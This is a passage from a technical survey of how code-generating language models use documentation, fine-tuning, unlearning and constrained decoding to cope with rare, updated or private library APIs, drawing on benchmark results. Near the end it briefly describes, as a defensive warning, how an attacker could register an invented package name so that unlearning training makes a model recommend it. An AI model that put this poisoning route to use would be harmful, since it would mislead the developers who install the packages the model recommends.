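Adding a documentation entry to every prompt raised GPT-4o's score on rare APIs by 9 points but lowered its score on common ones by 39, so it did worse overall than with no documentation. With an entry in the prompt, its scores in all three groups were close to 50%. That is roughly what would happen if GPT-4o nearly always called the function it was shown, even when it would have called a better one without the entry.

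The size of the loss depends on the retriever's 50% setting, so it is a poor guide to how any particular search system would perform. In a separate test with StarCoder2-3B, documentation hurt performance on common APIs unless the retriever was right more than 80% of the time. With rare APIs, documentation helped even when the retriever was much less accurate, because the model got so few answers right without documentation that wrong retrievals could do little harm.

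The obvious solution is to leave the model's draft alone when it is probably right. Jain and colleagues combined two checks and retrieved documentation if either one failed:

- The function in the draft must exist in an index of all the AWS and Azure functions they had collected.
- The model's confidence in the function's name (its lowest token probability) must be at least 0.8.

The made-up function `get_latest_upgrade_details` fails the first check. The second check can catch a real function that is wrong for the task, if the model was unsure of it. With these checks, GPT-4o received documentation for 3% of the common APIs and 51% of the rare ones. Its overall score was 8.20 points higher than without documentation, and the other four models compared gained between 7 and 16 points.

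On rare APIs, GPT-4o did better with these checks than when it received an entry every time, presumably because the checks protected correct drafts from wrong entries. But neither check covers the parameters. CodeGemma's call to `complete_lifecycle_action` with the made-up parameter `LifecycleHookToken` would pass if the model gave the function's name a high enough probability. The method also needs a complete index and access to token probabilities, and the model has to write the call twice whenever an entry is retrieved.

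### How often does a real search find the right entry?

A recent test suggests that for web services, real searches are often worse than the one Jain and colleagues simulated. A web service runs on someone else's server, and a program uses it by sending a request to a host (the server's address) and endpoint (a path on that server). For *SCCGBench*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected GitHub code that sends requests to services listed on RapidAPI, an API marketplace. They gave models a short description of each request, such as "Get current weather for location", and asked them to write the code.

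The table gives the percentage of 612 test requests for which the model's code used the right host, endpoint and method (such as GET, for fetching data). The ranges in the third column cover two embedding models, and those in the last column cover two prompts.

| Model | No documentation | BM25 search | Embedding search | Right documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.65 | 19.28 | 25.49 | 88.73–89.38 |
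| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 2.94 | 20.26 | 25.65–28.27 | 89.22–89.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.76 | 20.10 | 22.71–26.80 | 76.47–81.86 |

With the right documentation, a model with 7 billion parameters did better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion and ran with its reasoning turned off. Writing the request is evidently easy once the model has the right endpoint, so the main difficulty is finding it. BM25 had the right endpoint among its first ten results for only 34% of the requests, and the embedding models for 52% to 54%. The generated code used the right endpoint far less often than that, so models often failed to use it even when it was among the first ten results.

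Part of the difficulty comes from the test. "Get current weather for location" doesn't identify which of the many weather services the original programmer used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a request to OpenWeatherMap, a well-known public weather service. The test counts this as wrong, but the code might have served a user perfectly well. The 3.76% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model's code would be useful. A developer who has already chosen a service can name it in the prompt, which makes the search much easier.

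### What if the documentation contradicts what the model learned?

When an API has changed, the prompt has to override a call the model may have learned well. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 270 updates to popular Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and scikit-learn. Of these, 45 replace a deprecated function with a different one, 128 modify an existing function (usually its parameters), and 97 add a new function. All the updates came out after December 2023, later than the training data of the 11 models in the study.

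The models had to write a short program that demonstrates the updated API. The prompt contained either a brief description of the change or that description plus the full documentation, always for the right API. Ashik and colleagues measured two things. The adoption rate is the share of programs that made at least some attempt to use the update, as judged by GPT-5 mini, which agreed with human reviewers 91.4% of the time. The executable rate is the share of those programs that ran without an error. The table gives averages over the 11 models in percent, first with the description alone and then with documentation:

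| Type of update | Adoption rate | Executable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced function | 59 / 95 | 46 / 77 |
| Modified function | 77 / 87 | 44 / 58 |
| New function | 88 / 97 | 38 / 64 |
| All | 75 / 93 | 43 / 66 |

Documentation improved the results more than anything else in the study, including a larger model. The executable rate covers only programs that adopted the update, so it has to be combined with the adoption rate. Each condition had 2,970 programs. When the model had only the description, about 34% of them both adopted the update and ran, compared with about 58% when it also had the documentation. Even these figures are generous, because a program can run without an error and still do the wrong thing.

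Modified functions were the hardest. A modified function keeps its name, so a model can call it the old way and still appear to be using the right function. On these functions, documentation lowered two models' executable rate (the share of programs that run), from 78% to 70% for GPT-4o mini and from 42% to 14% for CodeLlama-13B. One possible reason is that full documentation lists many optional parameters, and a model that tries more of them has more chances to make a mistake.

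Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the average executable rate from 66% to 74%. About four fifths of that gain came from the self-check. Under this best set-up, 195 programs still did not use the update. In 42% of them, the model ignored the documentation, and in another 16% it used only the old API. When the function was new, the most common failure was to call a different function that doesn't exist.

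A NumPy update added the function `unique_values`. GPT-4o mini had the function's documentation in its prompt but called the older `np.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. The program would still have printed the right values, so some of these failures are harmless. They matter more when the old function has been removed or now behaves differently.

Another 781 programs adopted the update but failed to run. Almost half of these failures had nothing to do with the update. Wrong parameters caused 27%, and false assumptions about how the function behaves caused 16%. In one program, GPT-4o mini correctly called SciPy's new `cubature` function, which computes integrals, but set its `rule` parameter to `'genz-malek'`, which is not an accepted value. This is probably a misspelling of Genz–Malik, a real integration method, although Ashik and colleagues describe it as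 an invented rule. A misspelling would be a copying error like the one that turned `getKey` into `Name`.

All 11 models are old, and most are small. Newer models probably follow documentation more closely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell back on familiar public services when it had no documentation, but with the right documentation in the prompt, it used the documented host in 98% of SCCGBench requests.

### Do models notice when the documentation has no answer?

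Sometimes none of the retrieved entries can help, because the library doesn't offer what the user wants or the search missed the right function. The model should then decline or ask for more information. Zan and colleagues left this decision to people. Their system could show a programmer the first five entries along with the options "None of the above" and "Not sure".

*Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Kim, Kim et al., 2024) tests whether models can judge for themselves if a query is answerable. In its opening example, a user wants to build a web page with NetsPresso, a library for compressing deep learning models. NetsPresso can't do that, but a language model wrote plausible code for it anyway.

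Their test has 1,016 requests, each with three API entries from a private, little-known or renamed library. The model must classify each request as answerable, partly answerable or unanswerable. To create unanswerable cases, they replaced the right entries with similar ones that don't solve the problem, or swapped in a request meant for another library. Partly answerable cases combine a request that the entries cover with one that they don't.

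Without extra training, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B got 31% to 37% right, where random guessing would give 33%. After training on about 6,600 similar cases, Gemma reached 46.7%, the best of the main results. But 492 of the 1,016 requests are unanswerable, so a program that always replied "unanswerable" would score 48%. Showing the models one example of each type from the same library improved their accuracy substantially.

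Current models may do much better, since all three in this test date from 2023 or 2024. The test also doesn't account for functions a model learned in training, which Kim and colleagues name as a limitation. A model can sometimes use such a function to write correct code even when the entries don't contain it. With a private library, however, the model has only the entries to work from.

### Do coding agents benefit from documentation?

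An agent can look up the documentation itself, open the library's source code, or run a call and read the error. Supplying documentation therefore helps only if it adds something the agent can't easily find in these ways.

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) addresses the same question using written descriptions of source files instead of API references. When a file the agent needed was withheld, a good description of it raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When the agent could read the file, the description made no difference across two model families and ten projects.

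Descriptions did help with readable code when they contained a rule that the code didn't show. In one small test, a program decided who could access a resource by using the first matching rule in a list. The requirement that rules apply in order of priority, with refusals winning ties, appeared only in the description. A weak model wrote a function that met this requirement in all three attempts with the description and in none of three without it.

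An agent can often read the source of an installed open-source library, so documentation that merely restates the code may add little. But a web service's code is on someone else's server, so the documentation may be the only reliable description of its endpoints.

*Code-QA-Bench* (2026) found that documentation modestly helped agents answer questions about well-known Python libraries. On 100 questions whose answers appear only in the documentation, access to it raised the scores of four models by 0.053 to 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions didn't involve writing code, and the models already knew a lot about these libraries. Several products, such as Context7, now supply coding agents with current library documentation, but independent tests of them are scarce.

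Agents may use a library poorly even when told to read its documentation. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, the researchers told agents to read the documentation and use the library for most of each program's functionality, but the agents still rewrote features it already had. With mature, human-written libraries, their programs scored 61.5 out of 100 for simplicity, on a scale where a program twice the size of an expert's scores 50. The agents passed about as many tests without a library, because the researchers had chosen problems that don't require one.

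## Can training teach a model a library it has not seen?

Training can teach a model to use an unfamiliar library, mainly if the training data shows the library in use. Models trained on descriptions or source code learned little or got worse. Small models trained on worked examples often beat the same models given documentation in the prompt instead. However, some lost general programming ability, and a new release can make the training out of date.

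### In the prompt or in the weights?

If a library's documentation is in the prompt, a new release only requires replacing the text. But for every request, the system has to find the right entry and the model has to read it. The search can fail, and the model may still follow what it learned in training instead of the documentation.

Knowledge stored in a model's weights doesn't have to be looked up or included in the prompt. But somebody has to prepare new training data for each release of the library, run the training and check that the model hasn't lost other skills. A model trained for the new version may also write code that breaks projects still using the old one.

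*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of systems that fix reported software problems, concludes that training suits knowledge a system reuses often, and works best alongside outside sources. Direct comparisons of the two are harder to interpret. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) calls their conclusions mixed and narrow, and notes that some tested models on Wikipedia paragraphs the models had presumably already seen. Tests with code can avoid this problem by using invented changes or very recent libraries.

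### Documentation as training data in 2020

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of documentation as training data in *Incorporating External Knowledge through Pre-training for Natural Language to Code Generation*. Their model, TranX, follows Python's grammar, so its code is always syntactically valid, but it still made up functions. When asked to choose a random file from the C drive, it called `random.savefig`, which doesn't exist.

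The model normally learned from 2,179 hand-checked pairs, each matching a request with a line or so of Python. Xu and colleagues first trained it on two larger sets of pairs. A classifier had extracted 100,000 question-code pairs from Stack Overflow, and the researchers made about 13,000 more from the documentation of Python's standard library. For each function, they wrote out calls with different combinations of optional arguments and paired each call with the first sentence of the function's description and the sentences about those arguments.

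The documentation covers functions in very different proportions from real use. The `curses` library, for text-based screens, has 178 entries and `json` has 17, but programmers ask about `json` far more often. Xu and colleagues therefore used BM25 to find the documentation pair most similar to each real example, and counted how often each pair came up. They then drew training pairs with probability

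P(y) = freq(y)^(1/τ) / Σ freq(y′)^(1/τ)

where freq(y) is the count for pair y and the sum runs over all documentation pairs. If one pair came up 100 times and another 4 times, τ = 1 would make the first 25 times as likely as the second. With τ = 2, the value they chose, it is only five times as likely, so rarely used functions still appear.

The table gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of tokens the output shares with a reference answer:

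| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Hand-checked pairs only | 27.20 |
| Plus Stack Overflow pairs | 28.14 |
| Plus documentation, not resampled | 27.84 |
| Plus documentation, resampled | 30.69 |

The documentation lowered the score slightly before Xu and colleagues resampled it and raised the score by 2.55 points afterward. When a second step reordered the model's candidate answers, the documentation added only 0.84 points, compared with 1.31 from the Stack Overflow pairs.

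The two sources together raised the share of correct tokens in API calls from 31.5% to 36.8%. For the random file, the model now wrote `random.choice(os.path.expanduser('C:\\'))`. Both functions exist, but this code picks a random character from the path instead of a file.

Results improved about as much for requests that used less common functions as for the others, which is encouraging for rare APIs. But the hand-checked pairs also covered Python's standard library, so this didn't test an unseen library. The resampling also depends on examples of real use, which a new library doesn't have. Xu and colleagues left that case to future work.

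### Can training replace what a model knows about an API?

Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CodeUpdateArena* with changes that GPT-4 invented, so no model could have seen them. One adds a `reverse` parameter to NumPy's sorting function `argsort`. The benchmark has 161 such changes to 54 Python functions, and 670 programming tasks in which the new behaviour is useful.

A solution counts only if it passes the tests with the updated function and fails at least one with the old function. This excludes programs that solve the task without the update. Liu and colleagues taught each model one update at a time, using either the updated function's documentation or two solved tasks that used it, mixed with examples for another update. The test was then a different task for the same update. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt:

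| Model | No information | Documentation in prompt | Trained on documentation | Trained on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 6.7B | 2.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B | 3.2 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 29.4 |

Training on the documentation had almost no effect, while training on solved tasks worked better than putting the documentation in the prompt. The scores in the prompt column are low partly because the models are small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 58.7% of the tasks with the same documentation in its prompt.

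The training also made some models worse at ordinary programming. On a sample of HumanEval problems, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 fell from 67.1% to 37.3% and CodeLlama from 39.8% to 17.0%, though DeepSeek-Coder v1 improved slightly. DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 learned to use the new feature, but its score on the benchmark's own tasks fell from 46.8% to 38.7% when every working program was counted, whether or not it used the update.

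In *CODESYNC*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) used real changes to the parameters of 220 APIs from six Python libraries, including pandas and PyTorch. They collected 15 calls to each API from GitHub and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each call for the old and the new version. They used ten of these pairs per API for training and five for testing, so the models had to write new calls to APIs they had trained on.

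All five training methods in the study helped models fill in the parameters. CodeLlama's BLEU score rose from 8.4 to as much as 31.6, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 8.0 to 24.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.3 without training on the updates. Wang and colleagues consider even the improved scores low, but BLEU compares each call with a single reference, so it penalises valid calls that use other optional arguments.

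About ten examples per API were enough, and using 50 added little. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and method, the trained model kept at least 90% of its five-attempt HumanEval score. DeepSeek-Coder was among these, but its score on multiple-choice questions about the updates fell from 31% to below 8% because it stopped following the instructions for how to answer. The study left out every API with fewer than 15 usable calls on GitHub, so it doesn't show whether the approach works for rare APIs.

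### Training a model to follow an update note

A model can also learn the general skill of following documentation that contradicts what it has memorized. *ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to do this on about 2,000 exercises based on the release notes of libraries such as NumPy and pandas. In each exercise, the model receives a note about a change and some code for the old version, and must rewrite the code for the new version. GPT-4 wrote the code and human experts checked it.

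The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. An attempt that was valid Python earned

reward = 3.5 × similarity − 1.5

where similarity, between 0 and 1, measures how close the attempt is to the reference code. An attempt with a similarity of 0.8 therefore earned 1.3, and invalid code earned −2. Rewarding only exact matches worked much less well. Wu and colleagues suggest that when all attempts at an exercise miss, they get the same reward, and the algorithm can't tell which was closest.

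They tested the models on CodeUpdateArena with the documentation in the prompt. The training had included neither its invented updates nor its type of task. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's score from 67.3% to 78.7%, above the 75.7% of the 32-billion-parameter version without this training, but lowered its score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, by 2.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same exercises raised its CodeUpdateArena score only to 69.4% and lowered its HumanEval+ score by at least 11.7 points. DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 gained 4.5 points from reinforcement learning and lost 5.7 from ordinary fine-tuning.

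These percentages are much higher than those in the table above because they count every program that passes the tests, even if it avoids the updated function, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from following the notes. The gain probably does not come from better programming in general, since scores on HumanEval+ fell.

The skill is useful because it still applies after a new library release. The model needs a correct note on each change, but no further training.

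### A private library, from documentation to exercises

In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models whole libraries, whereas an update usually changes one detail of a library the model already knows. Private libraries are hard to study, so they used two public ones that first appeared in 2024: ndonnx, for building machine learning models from array operations, and numba-cuda, for running Python on graphics processors. They wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx, each needing about five different APIs, and 187 for numba-cuda, each needing about seven.

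The researchers first gave models the signature and description of every API a task required, which removes search errors. With this help, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, still solved only 39% of the numba-cuda tasks, up from 30%, and 38% of the ndonnx tasks, up from 27%. In one failure, a smaller model had to multiply an array by a number. According to the documentation it was given, at least one input to `ndonnx.multiply` must be an ndonnx array, and `ndonnx.asarray` converts ordinary arrays. The model called `multiply` without converting anything. In another failure, it called `ndonnx.where` with one argument, although the signature in its prompt had three.

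Private libraries have little public code to learn from, so Zhang and colleagues had models write their own exercises, each with a task and a solution. Simply asking for them didn't work well. Of 200 exercises that DeepSeek-V3 wrote with the full ndonnx documentation in its prompt, 74% used fewer than four APIs and 46% had obvious errors when run. The researchers' method, PriCoder, builds the exercises in stages:

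1. It picks one to five APIs, favouring those that few accepted exercises use, and has the model write an exercise from their documentation.
2. It gives the model two or three accepted exercises to combine into a new one, which typically needs more APIs.
3. It discards any exercise whose code isn't valid Python, fails tests that the model wrote for it, or doesn't convince a language model that the task is realistic and the solution fits it.

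Running the code did most of the filtering, as only 15% to 44% of the syntactically valid ndonnx solutions passed their tests. In a manual check, 99 of 100 accepted exercises were sound, and 14 of 100 that the language model had rejected were also sound.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on their own exercises, 20,000 for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt. "Exact documentation" means the entries for all the required APIs and no others.

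| Model and library | Neither | Exact documentation | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, ndonnx | 20.4 | 38.1 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, ndonnx | 23.4 | 52.6 | 48.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ndonnx | 15.9 | 30.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, numba-cuda | 10.6 | 18.0 | 24.1 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, numba-cuda | 16.0 | 25.0 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, numba-cuda | 8.1 | 13.1 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

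Training alone beat putting the exact documentation in the prompt in five of six cases, and combining the two always did best. When a search had to find the documentation, the combination often did worse than training alone, because the search found at most 23% of the APIs a task needed and filled the prompt with irrelevant ones.

Training on one library's exercises didn't help with the other, so the models had learned about the particular library they were trained on. Removing the exercises most similar to the test tasks made little difference.

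The ndonnx results are better evidence about unseen libraries, because the models could probably already use some of numba-cuda's common functions. numba-cuda continues the GPU part of Numba, a much older library, and keeps its import name, `numba.cuda`. Before training, the models invented 8% of their calls to numba-cuda on average, compared with 26% for ndonnx, though they could rarely reproduce exact signatures for either library.

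The loss of general ability was mostly small. On HumanEval and MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama lost at most 2.6 points in one attempt, and sometimes gained slightly. DeepSeek-Coder lost up to 6.4 points.

For ndonnx, writing the exercises and training a model took 16 to 28 hours on a server with eight A100 processors. A company can reuse the exercises when it changes models. Training on exercises written by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B raised the 14-billion-parameter version's score on ndonnx from 24.6% to 53.2%. But the study used one version of each library, so it doesn't show how much of this work would have to be repeated after a new release. All the tuned models were small and came out in 2023 or 2024, and current models may benefit more from documentation alone.

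### When do exercises teach more than text?

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the libraries' source code, which a company always has, by having them write each function's code from its name, signature and description. This made the models worse at using the libraries. Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 23.4% to 19.8% on ndonnx and from 16.0% to 2.4% on numba-cuda, probably because the training practised writing the libraries' functions and the test required calling them.

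Training on plain descriptions has a similar problem. A model trained on a function's documentation learns to continue that text, but a programmer's request starts with a task, and the model has never practised getting from a task to the function. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model memorised lists of signatures from a recent library, cyclopts, but answered correctly only 2.7% of the time when asked for a parameter by its position. The result is weak evidence on its own, because the question may have been too hard for a model without instruction training, but it agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for documentation.

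Documentation helped in the 2020 study, which seems to be an exception, but Xu and colleagues had turned the documentation into very simple exercises, each pairing a request with a call.

Exercises provide some of the benefit even when the model isn't trained on them. Zhang and colleagues put the four most similar exercises into the prompt of an untuned model, which gave 38% to 76% of the improvement from training, depending on the model and library. For numba-cuda, this worked better than exact documentation. A company that can't train a model could still write and test exercises and let its coding assistant search them.

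Exercises seem most worthwhile when a task needs several calls that must fit together, as with the missing conversion to an ndonnx array. On ndonnx, the trained models used 62% of the APIs a task required, compared with 47% for untuned models that had the exact documentation. For a single call, a description in the prompt is usually enough. A short list of parameters more than doubled the share of valid calls in Jain and colleagues' test. Descriptions were also slightly better at preventing invented names. With exact documentation, 1.6% of ndonnx calls used functions that don't exist, compared with 4.3% after training.

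Exercises also have to be checked, and PriCoder's most effective filter would be hard to apply to a library that runs only on a company's own systems or that controls special hardware.

### Unlearning invented package names

Training can also make a model less likely to write names that don't exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on valid packages in the 2024 study of package hallucination cut the hallucination rate to as low as 2.66% for some models.

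Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, developed a more targeted method, adaptive unlearning. The model answers a programming request and lists the packages its code needs. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's package list and sorts the tokens of the answer into three groups, each with its own part in the training loss:

loss = 1.00 × L_valid + 1.25 × L_invented + 1.00 × L_other

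Lowering L_valid makes real package names more likely, and lowering L_invented makes invented ones less likely. L_other covers all remaining tokens and keeps the model's ordinary writing stable. An earlier version without L_other severely damaged the model's coding. When a request no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds of training on it, the model rewords the request and the process continues.

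For a request about Python web frameworks, the model recommended `wsgi` and `asgi` before training, which are names of technical standards. After training, it recommended `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`. This was an improvement, but `wsgiref` comes with Python and needs no installation, so checking only that a name exists is still a limited test.

The share of invented package names fell from 21.2% to 2.6% for a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion parameters and from 27.8% to 6.1% for one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average on four coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%.

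All 40 test requests, which Spracklen and colleagues describe as unseen, are rewordings of the 20 requests used in training. The results show that the improvement holds when requests are reworded, but not how often the models invent packages for a different task, which matters more to users.

The method also depends on a trustworthy package list. If an attacker registers an invented name before the list is saved, the name moves from the invented group to the valid one, and training makes the model recommend it more often. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. Spracklen and colleagues therefore advise using a saved list that someone has checked for such registrations.

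A saved list also goes out of date. If developers keep training with an old copy, the method will suppress the names of legitimate packages published since then. It will also treat a company's private packages as invented unless someone adds them to the list.

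## Which wrong names can compilers and constrained decoding catch?

Training only makes invented names less likely, but a check against a complete list of valid names can rule them out. A compiler runs this check after the model has finished writing, while constrained decoding runs it at every token as the model writes. Neither can detect a name that exists but is wrong for the task. A check that covers only part of a language can make a model choose a wrong name instead of the right one.

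### Four checks on one line

The line in which GraphCodeBERT's decoder replaced `GetKey()` with `Name` shows what each kind of check can do:

```text
Correct:        return GetKey() + ": " + GetValue();
Model's output: return Name + ": " + GetValue();
```

A grammar check tests only whether the line is well-formed C#, and it is. A scope check looks for a definition of each name that is valid at that point in the program. A type check tests whether each value fits its use, for example whether a function that needs text gets text. A test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. The outcome depends on what else the class contains:

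| What `Name` is in the class | Grammar | Scope | Types | Test of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not defined | accepts | rejects | | |
| A method, which needs parentheses | accepts | accepts | rejects | |
| A string inherited from another class | accepts | accepts | accepts | fails, unless `Name` equals the key |

In the last case, the code compiles. If `Name` contains "FooterLine", the method returns "FooterLine: someone" instead of "Signed-off-by: someone", and only comparing the output with the expected text would reveal the mistake. The type check is especially weak here because C# lets `+` join a string to almost any value, so even a number called `Name` would pass.

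### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding adds a check to the usual loop in which a model writes one token at a time:

1. The software draws a token according to the model's probabilities.
2. A checker decides whether the code so far, with this token added, could still become a valid program.
3. If it could, the software keeps the token and moves on to the next one.
4. If not, the software sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others so that they add up to 1, and draws again.

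In the invented example of a model that copies too little, `Name` has a probability of 0.30 and `GetKey` 0.24. If the checker blocks `Name`, the probability of `GetKey` rises to 0.24/0.70, or about 0.34. The model still has to choose `GetKey` over every other name the checker allows.

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built such a checker for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. One of their examples is this unfinished function:

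```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

| Next text | Grammar check | Type check | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejects | rejects | The parenthesis is still open |
| `ber` | accepts | rejects | It would produce `number`, an undeclared name |
| `()` | accepts | rejects | `num` is a number, so the program can't call it |
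| `, 10)` | accepts | rejects | `parseInt` needs a string |
| `.toString()` | accepts | accepts | |

CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` on its own and `.toString()` under the constraint.

An ordinary compiler can't check code during decoding because it is built to check finished programs. In the partial program `parseInt(num`, `num` is a number where `parseInt` expects a string, but the code is still acceptable because `.toString()` could follow. The checker therefore has to search for a sequence of operations that turns the number into a string.

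### Monitors that check names after a dot

An earlier system, the monitor in *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), checks only names that come after an object's name and a dot. When a model writes the dot, the monitor uses the same kind of analysis that code editors use to suggest completions. It works out the object's type and looks up its fields and methods, including those defined in other files and in libraries. It then blocks every token that can't begin or continue one of these names.

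In the main example, two models used `host` and `port` on an object that had no such members. With the monitor, one of them, SantaCoder, chose members that existed and reproduced the original code.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,420 methods from 100 Java projects, giving each model six attempts per task. With the monitor, the share of tasks with at least one attempt that compiled rose from 60.0% to 73.0% for SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and from 62.7% to 74.3% for OpenAI's much larger text-davinci-003. Putting relevant project code in the prompt raised SantaCoder's rate to 66.4%, and adding the monitor raised it to 78.1%, so the two techniques complement each other.

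Agreement with the original code improved much less. SantaCoder's score for reproducing the original sequence of names rose from 38.1 to 40.7 out of 100, so many of the additional programs that compiled probably still differed from what the programmer wrote.

This monitor wouldn't have reacted to the bare `Name` in the C# line because no dot comes before it. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that analysis of unfinished code relies on heuristics, which can suggest wrong names and leave out right ones.

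### Does constraining types produce better programs?

Mündler and colleagues tested their checker on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, with six open models of 2 to 34 billion parameters. About 94% of the compilation errors were type errors, which here include undeclared names, and the other 6% were syntax errors. When models wrote functions from descriptions, the type checker cut the number of programs that didn't compile by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. A perfect grammar check would have cut it by only 9.0% and 4.8%.

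The gain in working programs was smaller, at 3.5% on average in relative terms. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, solved 81.8% of HumanEval problems, up from 79.6%. The median time per problem increased by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The extra time comes from the checker, because a rejected token doesn't require another run of the model. Rejections were also rare. With the smallest model, the checker accepted the first token drawn 99.4% of the time.

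Most of the remaining errors came from programs that the models never finished writing. CodeLlama 34B, for instance, tried to use `.sort` on a number. When the checker blocked this, the model wrote `.toString` instead and kept adding calls until it hit the limit.

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) retested the same checker and reached the opposite conclusion. They used the same six models and ran each setting ten times. Unconstrained models solved more problems in 22 of 24 settings, and the differences in the other two were not statistically significant. At the lowest temperature, the constraint reduced the share of HumanEval problems that Qwen2.5 32B solved from 82.3% to 72.3%. It even reduced the model's compilation rate, from 98.1% to 90.9%.

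The checker doesn't support all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues used it only to rewrite programs that had already failed to compile. But Biagiola and colleagues used it on every program, including those the model would have written correctly without it. Of the 4,231 programs that the smallest model wrote without constraints and that compiled, the checker would have rejected 982 (23%).

One of these programs calls a helper function, `isPalindrome`, and defines it further down. TypeScript allows this, but the checker accepts only functions that are already defined. Under constrained decoding, the model wrote `is`, and the checker blocked the rest of the name. The model then completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for invalid numbers. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers.

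The same could happen to the C# line. If the class defines `GetKey` below the method in question, or a build tool generates it later, an incomplete checker would block `GetKey` and allow an inherited `Name`.

Biagiola and colleagues also tested a checker that accepts every valid file in TOML, a simple format for settings files. It raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 40.3% to 41.3% for one with 32 billion. It made no difference to Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters and almost never made syntax errors. When the researchers altered the checker's grammar to forbid the optional space before the equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's share fell from 62.5% to 1.9%.

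The safest way to use an incomplete checker is therefore probably to let the model write freely and apply the constraint only after a compilation error, as Mündler and colleagues did. As models improve, their code will contain fewer such errors for the constraint to fix.

### How many library errors can static analysis find?

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, is harder in Python than in TypeScript or C# because Python code often doesn't state the types of its variables. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) measured how much static analysis can still find in code that uses libraries.

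One study defined a hallucination as code that would work if some imagined function or argument existed. In practice, it counted programs that stopped with one of four Python errors: a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute or a wrong type. By this measure, 8.1% to 40% of responses contained a hallucination, depending on the model and benchmark. The six models tested included Claude 3 and GPT-4, which are now old.

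The measure is broader than its name suggests. The paper's examples include `tf.Session()` and `sklearn.externals`, which both existed in earlier versions of their libraries, and `numpy_indexed`, a real package that was evidently not installed. However, the measure excludes `NameError`, so it doesn't count undefined variables.

Pyright, a type checker for Python, flagged between 14% and 85% of the programs with a hallucination. It did best on DS-1000, a set of data science problems, and worst on BigCodeBench, which covers 139 libraries. It also raised many false alarms. Only 34% of the GPT-4 programs it flagged on BigCodeBench contained an error.

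A tool can also flag a faulty program for an unrelated reason, so Miranda-Pena and colleagues checked about 600 failures by hand. The table gives percentages of these failures, where "flagged" means by Pyright or a similar tool, Mypy:

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| Odex | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
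| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

Better tools could close some of the gap between the last two columns. For example, averaging one column of a pandas table gives a different type from averaging two, and a tool has to track this through the program. Even better tools couldn't catch the remaining 23% to 51.5% of errors. Some depend on the data, such as a column that mixes text and numbers. Others occur because the request doesn't specify the input type, so the model may write code for a pandas table when the test supplies a NumPy array. Some are in the benchmark's own test code and aren't the model's fault.

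Miranda-Pena and colleagues also turned library documentation into a grammar and used it to constrain the output of three small models. The share of responses with a hallucination fell in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the share of problems solved also fell in six of the nine. The average response time rose from 22.3 to 34.8 seconds.

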